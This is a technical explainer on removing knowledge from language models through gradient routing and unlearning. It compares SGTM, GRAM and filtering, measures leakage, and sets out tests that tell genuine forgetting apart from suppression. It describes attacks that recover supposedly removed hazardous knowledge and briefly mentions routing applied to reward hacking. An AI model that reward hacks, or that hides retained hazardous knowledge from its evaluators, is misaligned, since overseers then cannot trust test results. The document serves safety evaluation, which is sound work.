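Cloud and colleagues tested this on their 28-million-parameter story model, trained from scratch on 400,000 stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They withheld the labels of some forget stories and treated those stories as retain data, so the original and added units all helped predict them and all the weights could learn from them. They trained at least five models per setting and measured how much each unlearning method raised the loss on correctly labelled forget stories.

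Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the forget loss more than filtering did, and this was still true after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to that retraining. Ablation also made the routed model worse at retain stories, so some of the rise in forget loss probably came from general damage to the model.

DEMix, which has a separate expert for each domain, did much worse. At every labelling rate below 100%, removing its forget expert made the model better at forget stories. With half the labels missing, for example, the forget expert would train on about 40,000 stories. The retain expert would train on the other 40,000 forget stories and 320,000 retain stories, so it would get as much training on trees and far more on English in general.

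DEMix can't absorb unmarked examples because only one expert per layer processes a given story. When an unmarked forest story goes through the retain expert, the forward pass doesn't include what the forget expert has learned about forests, so the retain expert has to learn it too.

Absorption may also help when the labels cover only part of a topic. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words in the 700-million-parameter virology model, which was also trained from scratch. After ablation, repair and a short retraining on two forget examples, the loss on biology text, excluding those 20 words, was still 0.171 above its starting value, compared with 0.032 for general web text. The routed units must therefore have held more than the ability to predict those words.

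### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a 64-million-parameter model, trained from scratch on children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish. The retain set was 466 million tokens of English, and the forget set was 718 million tokens of Spanish. In each block, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units were forget parameters. The model trained on a random quarter of the English stories with the forget parameters off, and the rest of the English stories were unlabelled. The researchers then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

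The filtered models' forget loss fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through the filter. SGTM's forget loss fell much more slowly and was higher than filtering's at every nonzero rate of missed labels. SGTM's retain loss was also higher, so the researchers compared the models throughout training to check that SGTM hadn't just produced a worse model.

With 1% of the Spanish stories unmarked, SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering at any given retain loss. Its final forget loss nearly matched that of a model trained with a perfect filter. But the model trained with the imperfect filter reached SGTM's final retain loss after only about 80% of its training. Using SGTM to protect against a small labelling error therefore took about a fifth of the training compute in this comparison.

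### Measuring leakage

A higher forget loss doesn't directly show how much the retained parameters learned from the missed stories. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from which they could read how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach any given Spanish loss. They define leakage as

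$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same forget loss}}{\text{unmarked forget tokens in the routed run}}.$$

With 20% of the Spanish stories unmarked, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens. After ablation, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

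Leakage under filtering is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from the missed examples. A filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish tokens to let only 965,000 through. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unmarked.

Leakage was lower in larger models at every rate of missed labels, across sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. The forget parameters included one attention head and 64 hidden units per block at every size, so they made up a smaller share of the larger models, falling from 12.5% to about 3% in the MLPs. But the larger models also trained on more text, which gave the forget parameters more time to specialise, so size may not be the only cause. The trend was also tested only in very small models, over an eightfold range of sizes.

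The absolute leakage numbers may be too low because Shilov and colleagues measured them without the token-bias adjustment they used in their other experiments. If ablation made Spanish words artificially improbable, the model would seem to have learned less Spanish than it had. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from medicine, because many Spanish tokens almost never occur in the retain set.

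### Where unmarked examples send their updates

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption inside the network by measuring gradients in a bilingual model trained with perfect labels. They ran test stories through it with all the parameters on and no masks, as if the stories were unlabelled. They computed the relative gradient norm, $\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$, separately for the forget and retained parameters. This norm is the size of the gradient relative to that of the weights.

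Spanish stories mostly produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retained parameters, while English stories mostly did the reverse. The forget parameters also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. Shilov and colleagues take this as evidence for absorption.

The retained parameters fit the explanation less well. Their gradients from Spanish were only slightly weaker than those from English, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's size may not capture what the model learns from an update, and that its direction probably matters too. They also measured the gradients in a model that had already separated the languages using perfect labels, not during a run with missing labels.

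### Half the labels in a larger model

Roland and colleagues ran the largest test with missing labels and training from scratch. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text and the same four specialised domains as their larger models, and removed the labels from half of the training data. In GRAM, unlabelled text ran through all four modules and updated everything. The other two methods treated it as general text.

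| Method | General text | Forgotten domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Frozen model with adapters | Not compared here | 0.85 |

The numbers are compute ratios averaged over three runs. With GRAM, the model forgot far more than with the other methods and lost little general performance. The adapters gave no advantage over filtering because the model they were attached to had already been trained on the unlabelled specialised text.

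Roland and colleagues think absorption is the likely cause but haven't tested it directly. They also evaluated only the model with all four modules removed. Unlabelled virology text can update the cybersecurity module too, so the result doesn't show that a developer could keep one module and still remove the model's knowledge of the other domains.

The missing labels in the bilingual test were also random, so the unmarked examples resembled the marked ones, which makes absorption easier. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous material written in slang, and the forget parameters may have few useful features for text unlike anything marked. SGTM's results on Wikipedia are more reassuring because the biology missed there was in articles on other subjects.

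### When retain examples are marked as forget

The opposite mistake is to mark a retain example as forget. The example then updates only the forget parameters, so ablation removes what the model learned from it unless it learned the same thing from other retain examples. Filtering loses this knowledge too. But with routing, the forget parameters may also develop features for ordinary text, and they can then absorb unlabelled retain examples just as they absorb forget examples.

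Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual setup. The true-positive rate is the share of Spanish stories that the classifier correctly marks as forget, and the false-positive rate is the share of English stories that it wrongly marks as forget. The researchers compared SGTM with filtering over a grid of the two rates and always kept 10% of the English stories, correctly labelled, as the retain group.

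SGTM had a clearly higher forget loss over most of the grid, with the largest advantage at true-positive rates between 0.4 and 0.8. Filtering could match it only at a true-positive rate of 1. SGTM's retain loss was also higher almost everywhere, with the biggest gap when the classifier was good. The comparison somewhat disadvantages filtering at high false-positive rates, because the filtered models trained for only one pass over the remaining stories. A developer who replaced the discarded text would probably get a better model.

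The grid also makes false positives look less harmful than they would be for a rare topic. Half of the stories were Spanish, so if a classifier had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 94% of the stories it marked would be Spanish. If only 1% of the documents were forget examples, about 14% of the documents marked by the same classifier would be forget examples, and the forget parameters would train mostly on retain text.

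### Choosing what to mark

A developer using routing should label the clear forget examples and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled. Routing can use a stricter threshold than filtering because absorption may handle some of the examples the classifier misses. The labelled examples should cover the different forms the material takes, including some that the classifier tends to miss, even if people have to find those by hand. The forget parameters also need enough capacity to learn the topic, or they won't predict the unlabelled examples well enough to absorb them.

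The retain group needs the cleanest labels. If a forget example ends up there, the model trains on it with the forget parameters off, so the retained parameters have to learn all of it, as in the first row of the earlier table. Choosing the group at random from all the text the classifier left unmarked is therefore risky. If the group is a tenth of that text, about a tenth of the missed forget examples will be in it. It is safer to use documents that the classifier scores as very unlikely to be forget examples, or sources that a person has checked.

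No experiment has varied the size of this group on its own. Shilov and colleagues used 25% of the retain data in the main bilingual test and 10% on Wikipedia. Roland and colleagues trained on about 40% of the general text with all modules off. A reasonable starting share would be 10 to 25%, or more if ablation noticeably hurts general performance and clean text is available. In story models trained on fully labelled data, Roland and colleagues found that reducing retain-side masking from all general text to none slightly lowered the compute ratio on forgotten topics, from 0.77 to 0.71. A small retain group doesn't seem to weaken forgetting, though the models also got worse at general stories.

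Plain filtering is the better choice when the labels are essentially complete and the developer needs only the restricted model. Labels may be this complete if the forget set is everything from one publisher, or all files in one programming language. Filtering then removes at least as much of the target knowledge, keeps more general capability and is simpler to run. It makes less sense when relevant passages are scattered through other documents, or when the developer also wants a model that has the knowledge.

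### Evidence from fine-tuning

All the leakage measurements come from models trained from scratch. For fine-tuning, the closest evidence is Ward and colleagues' Qwen3-32B experiment, where they marked only a fifth of the reward hacks. It shows that routing can suppress a behaviour when most of the labels are missing, but it doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed the unmarked hacks.

The smaller error alone might explain part of the result. GRAFT did better than a forget adapter trained in advance and then frozen, which suggests that something else contributed. But in their toy reinforcement learning tasks, Ward and colleagues didn't find the strong separation in gradient norms between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had found between parameter groups, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

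Absorption may well be weaker for facts learned in fine-tuning. In the bilingual run with 20% of the Spanish unmarked, the forget parameters had about 574 million marked Spanish tokens to learn from, while a company may have only a few hundred marked letters. GRAFT's two adapters are also the same size and both start with an output of zero, so at first neither has much of an advantage in learning from an unmarked letter. Training the forget adapter on the marked letters first might give it an advantage, but mainly for facts that those letters contain.

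A developer could measure leakage in fine-tuning with invented facts about authors, such as those in TOFU. The routed run would mark only some of the questions about the authors to be forgotten. Ordinary fine-tuning runs with different numbers of those questions would give the comparison curve. The unmarked questions should include some that reword marked facts and some whose facts appear nowhere else, and the developer should report leakage separately for each kind.

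## Testing whether the information is gone

A model can fail a test on the forget set because it has lost the information, or because something stops it from using information it still has. Cloud and colleagues call unlearning robust only if the model lacks the internal mechanisms or knowledge for the task. A reviewer can start with quick tests that measure the model's performance as it stands, and then try to bring the information back. Every test needs a comparison with a model that never had the information, since that model will also get some answers right.

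### Loss on the forget set

The simplest measurement is the next-token loss on forget text, but ablation can raise this loss above that of a model never trained on the text. Suppose the forget text is a biography containing "her father worked as a florist", and the forget units learned to make "florist" more likely while the retained units learned to make it less likely. Once the forget units are removed, the retained units still suppress the word, so the model may give it a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8. A model never trained on the biography might give it one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9.

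Shilov and colleagues correct for this with their trained token biases. If $z_v$ is the score, or logit, that the model computes for token $v$, and $b_v$ is the token's bias, its probability becomes

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v + b_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + b_u}}.$$

Because the bias is the same in every context, it can make "florist" more likely everywhere, but it can't teach the model whose father was a florist. In the example, a bias of 6.9 raises the probability of "florist" about a thousandfold and brings the loss back to 6.9.

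Calibration may remove only part of the inflation, because Shilov and colleagues weight the retain loss 100 times as heavily as the forget loss. Suppose "florist" makes up 1% of the forget tokens and never occurs in the retain text, and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million at every position. Multiplying this probability by $k$ lowers the forget loss by $0.01 \ln k$ and adds about $0.0001\,k$ to the weighted retain loss. The total loss is lowest at $k = 100$, where the loss on "florist" is still 9.2. A reviewer can repeat the calibration with a smaller retain weight to see whether the forget loss keeps falling.

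An average loss can also mislead, because an average of 2 may mean that every token has a loss near 2, or that nine tokens in ten have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 11. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the calibrated loss of each biology token for the models they trained from scratch on Wikipedia. Compared with filtering, SGTM shifted the distribution toward moderately higher losses without producing a long tail, so its high average isn't due to a few tokens with extreme losses.

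Even this distribution is too coarse to detect isolated facts. If "florist" is one of 50 tokens in a biography, lowering its loss from 6.9 to 0.11 reduces the average by only 0.14. An ablated model could therefore fully retain the fact and still have an average loss close to the control's. The reviewer should measure the loss separately on the words that state the facts.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

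In the usual multiple-choice test, the model answers with a letter from A to D. A model that always answers A will score about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for remaining knowledge in 23 public checkpoints, or saved versions of models, that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. The checkpoints' standard accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions had fallen toward chance, while their general performance had held up.

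They then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. For a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the log-probability is

$$\ln p(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. This count doesn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

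Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. The methods with the best standard scores work like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text triggering a hidden response. After unlearning, certain hidden units respond 20 to 100 times as strongly to such text but still respond weakly to other text. The noise they add disrupts the calculation of the answer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had described a similar effect in RMU, which floods the internal vectors with "junk" on hazardous text. Removing the junk restored a significant part of the knowledge, but not all of it.

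With gradient ascent (which raises the forget loss directly), NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR (a method meant to resist tampering), the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that these methods amplify hidden units that were already active on all text, usually by 3 to 50 times and in TAR by up to several hundred times. The damage therefore extends beyond cybersecurity.

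Direct interventions support the conclusion that much of the knowledge remained. In some checkpoints, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 hidden units to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again, while restoring random units had almost no effect. In checkpoints from two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the internal vectors raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

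Neither press account describes any of the six named methods as routing, and the checkpoints all come from applying unlearning to existing models. The finding therefore can't be extended to models that learned the forget material in separate parameters. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating hazardous information during training as an alternative, but their count isn't evidence that this works better. REX might also hide some of the information, since its low scores before further fine-tuning depend heavily on an RMU cleanup.

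There is also some evidence that the answer format does not conceal remaining knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families and found that accuracy measured from the models' outputs correlated strongly with accuracy measured from their logits. The two studies could both be right if Jang and colleagues compared the scores of the answer letters. A model can consistently prefer the wrong letter while still recognising the right text, so a reviewer should run both tests.

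When ranking the answer texts by probability, the reviewer has to decide whether to divide by length, because long answers usually have a lower total probability than short ones. Correct answers may also read more naturally than the wrong ones, which would let a model without the knowledge score above 25%. A control model trained without the forget set shows how much of the score comes from such clues.

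### Rewording the questions and reading the vectors

A model may also seem to have forgotten information when it fails only on the wording used in the standard test. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft study in which researchers changed the questions, used strategic prompts, and found less forgetting than the standard tests had suggested. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That maximum is a poor guide to how a typical method performs, but it shows how much a pass on fixed questions can mislead.

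A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests for this by removing the direction in the model's vectors that controls refusal, then measuring WMDP accuracy again. If accuracy returns, the model was declining to answer questions it could still answer. The paper also examines free-text answers, which can show whether a low-scoring model is refusing, guessing or producing nonsense.

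A reviewer with access to the network can look for the information inside it, without prompting it. Cloud and colleagues did this with a small image network, trained from scratch, that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. Gradient routing sent the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. The researchers then trained a separate decoder, which they called a certificate, to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same output for every picture of 0 to 4. This failure wasn't simply due to learning the code from one group of digits, because without routing, a code learned that way had allowed good reconstructions of the other group.

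For a language model, the equivalent is a small classifier, or probe, trained to predict the answer from the retained model's internal vectors. A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find. A powerful probe can also learn the answers from its training examples, so its test questions need to cover different facts. The reviewer should train the same probe on a control model's vectors, since some answers may be predictable from the question alone.

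### Relearning from other facts

Relearning tests are harder to pass by hiding information, but they have to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on the sentence about the florist and then asks about the father's trade, a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew it before the fine-tuning.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger solved this problem by giving the attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost, then testing the model on others that nobody could infer from those. For example, the attacker might fine-tune the model on the birthplaces of 150 people and then ask it about 50 others. Training on the 150 can't teach the model where the others were born, but it can remove a general suppression of such answers. If accuracy on the other 50 rises well above chance, the information was still in the weights.

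*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes some of the experiments, which tested methods including RMU, raising the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning data contained all the facts to be removed, but not in the test's multiple-choice format. For one of the four datasets, the researchers first taught the model the facts by fine-tuning. 凤凰网 reports that the attack restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that originally scored 80% would return to about 70%. As in the study of the 23 checkpoints, these methods changed finished models, so the result doesn't measure routing.

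A weak attack can make any model look secure. With too few steps or a poor learning rate, it may fail to recover information that is only suppressed, so the reviewer should first try the attack on a model known to contain suppressed information. If the attack can't recover facts from that model, its failure on the ablated model isn't evidence that the information is gone.

### How quickly SGTM's biology returns

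Shilov and colleagues used a different relearning test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models, which they trained from scratch. They fine-tuned every parameter on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. They measured how much training each model needed to reach the biology loss of an ordinary, unfiltered model.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
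|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model's quick recovery shows that the attack works. The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text to recover, about two thirds of all the biology in the original training data. This is strong evidence that the SGTM model's retained parameters held much less biology knowledge than the RMU model's parameters did.

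SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less convincing. The SGTM model had a higher loss on general text, and a worse model may take longer to learn anything. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues stopped some filtered runs early, when their retain loss matched SGTM's, and fine-tuned those models on biology too. Late in fine-tuning, SGTM's loss converged to that of the matched weak-filter model.

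At a matched retain loss, SGTM starts with a higher biology loss than the weakly filtered model. The two losses converge during fine-tuning, so SGTM's must fall faster early on. Some of its initial advantage is therefore superficial, but the rest is about as hard to reverse as weak filtering. A single recovery time would have hidden this, so reviewers should compare the whole curves, especially the first steps.

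This test is also broader than the split-facts test, because biology articles repeat the same concepts, and fine-tuning on them teaches biology even to a model that never learned any. The split-facts test is better for detecting hidden facts, but the time needed to recover a whole subject better indicates how much effort an attacker would need.

Claims about GRAM, which was also trained from scratch, need the same care. AE Studio (2026), whose researchers led the work, says in a press release that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the removed information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, acknowledges that the evaluations measured next-token prediction and not performance on real tasks, so a reviewer would still need to test directly for the removed facts and skills.

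### Two examples in the virology model

Cloud and colleagues used a much smaller attack on their 700-million-parameter virology model, also trained from scratch. After the retraining on two forget examples, the loss had risen from its original value by 0.15 more on biology text than on general web text. The model therefore gave a typical biology token about 14% less probability than general damage alone would explain, which is a small effect after such a light attack. However, the general training text also contained biology, so a model trained without the forget set might have done only slightly worse. That model's loss after the same repair and retraining would show whether routing had removed most or very little of what the forget set taught.

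### Later training and compression

Developers often fine-tune a model again for reasons unrelated to the forgotten material, and this can accidentally restore the knowledge. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data did so in REX's ablated and cleaned Qwen3.5. A reviewer should therefore also test the model after fine-tuning it on ordinary, unrelated data, even if nobody expects an attack.

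A model's score can rise after such training without the model recovering any facts, because instruction data can teach it to follow the test's format. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* applies matched fine-tuning to the original Llama model, which shows how the training affects a model that still has the knowledge. Measuring how much the score can rise through format alone requires a second control, a model that never had the knowledge. If this control and the ablated model both go from 32% to 38%, the rise isn't evidence of recovery.

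The reviewer should also test the model in the form people will run. Developers often compress models, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding could cancel part of the change. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* tests for this with TOFU's invented authors. Its reference model, trained only on the retained authors, gave correct answers about the other authors an average probability of 0.104. A probability far below that in an unlearned model would be suspicious too, since suppression can make a correct answer less likely than an ordinary guess.

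Deleting a forget adapter is too large a change for rounding to undo. Rounding could still affect any suppression that the retained weights learned during training.

### Information supplied in the prompt

No removal method stops a model from using information in its prompt. If a user pastes in the biography, or a search tool returns it, a capable model should answer "florist" when asked about the father's trade. Shilov and colleagues note that data filtering has this weakness and expect SGTM to share it. A developer who needs to prevent such answers must control the prompts, the tools or the outputs.

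The test is still useful because a wrong answer can reveal suppression. A model that never trained on the biography can copy "florist" from the prompt, but RMU may corrupt the unlearned model's vectors for the biography as it reads. If the filtered control answers correctly and the unlearned model produces nonsense, something in the unlearned model is reacting to the subject. The reviewer should also test similar passages about other people, to check whether the model has become worse at reading in general.

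A test on a dangerous subject might put a textbook chapter in the prompt and ask a question that requires several steps of reasoning. This measures how much the model can help someone who supplies the facts. A high score doesn't mean that unlearning failed, but the developer should know the score before treating the model as harmless.

### A minimum test set for a fine-tuned model

For the company that fine-tunes on customer letters, the most important comparison is with a filtered control, which is the same model and retained adapter trained on only the letters the company may keep. The company should train at least three of these controls with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. It also needs the unmodified pretrained model and the complete model before ablation for comparison.

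Before training, the company can add letters from invented customers, with details that nobody could guess from one another. Some of these customers should appear only in marked letters, and others only in unmarked letters that the routing is supposed to absorb. The filtered controls must not be trained on either group. A third group should appear in no letters, so that questions about them show how often the ablated model guesses correctly. With 200 four-choice questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 3 points, so smaller sets will detect only a large leak.

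| Test | Control model | What a false pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated loss on the words that state each fact | Filtered control with its own calibration; complete model | A high average from a few suppressed words |
| Letter choice, answer-text ranking, reworded and free-text questions | Filtered control; pretrained model | Low letter accuracy while the right text ranks first |
| Fine-tuning on half of the forgotten facts, then testing the other half | Filtered control with the same fine-tuning, at a similar retain loss; a model known to be hiding facts | Little recovery because the attack is weak or the model is damaged |
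| Fine-tuning on unrelated data, then repeating the questions | Filtered control and complete model with the same fine-tuning | A low score measured only before the extra training |
| Questions with the fact in the prompt | Filtered control; the same test on unrelated passages | Failure to read the passage, mistaken for forgetting |
| Ordinary letters and general knowledge | Filtered control; pretrained model | Apparent forgetting caused by general damage |

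The company should run these tests on the final, compressed model, after any repair training. The ablated model passes a forgetting test if its result falls within the range of the filtered controls. If it scores below all of them, the company should check again for suppression or general damage.

When a test fails, the groups of facts help locate the cause. If the pretrained model already answers a real customer's question, deleting an adapter can't remove that answer. If the ablated model reproduces invented details only from unmarked letters, the retained adapter probably learned them there. If it also reproduces details that appeared only in marked letters, the company should check the masks and the optimiser, because those letters should never have changed the retained adapter.
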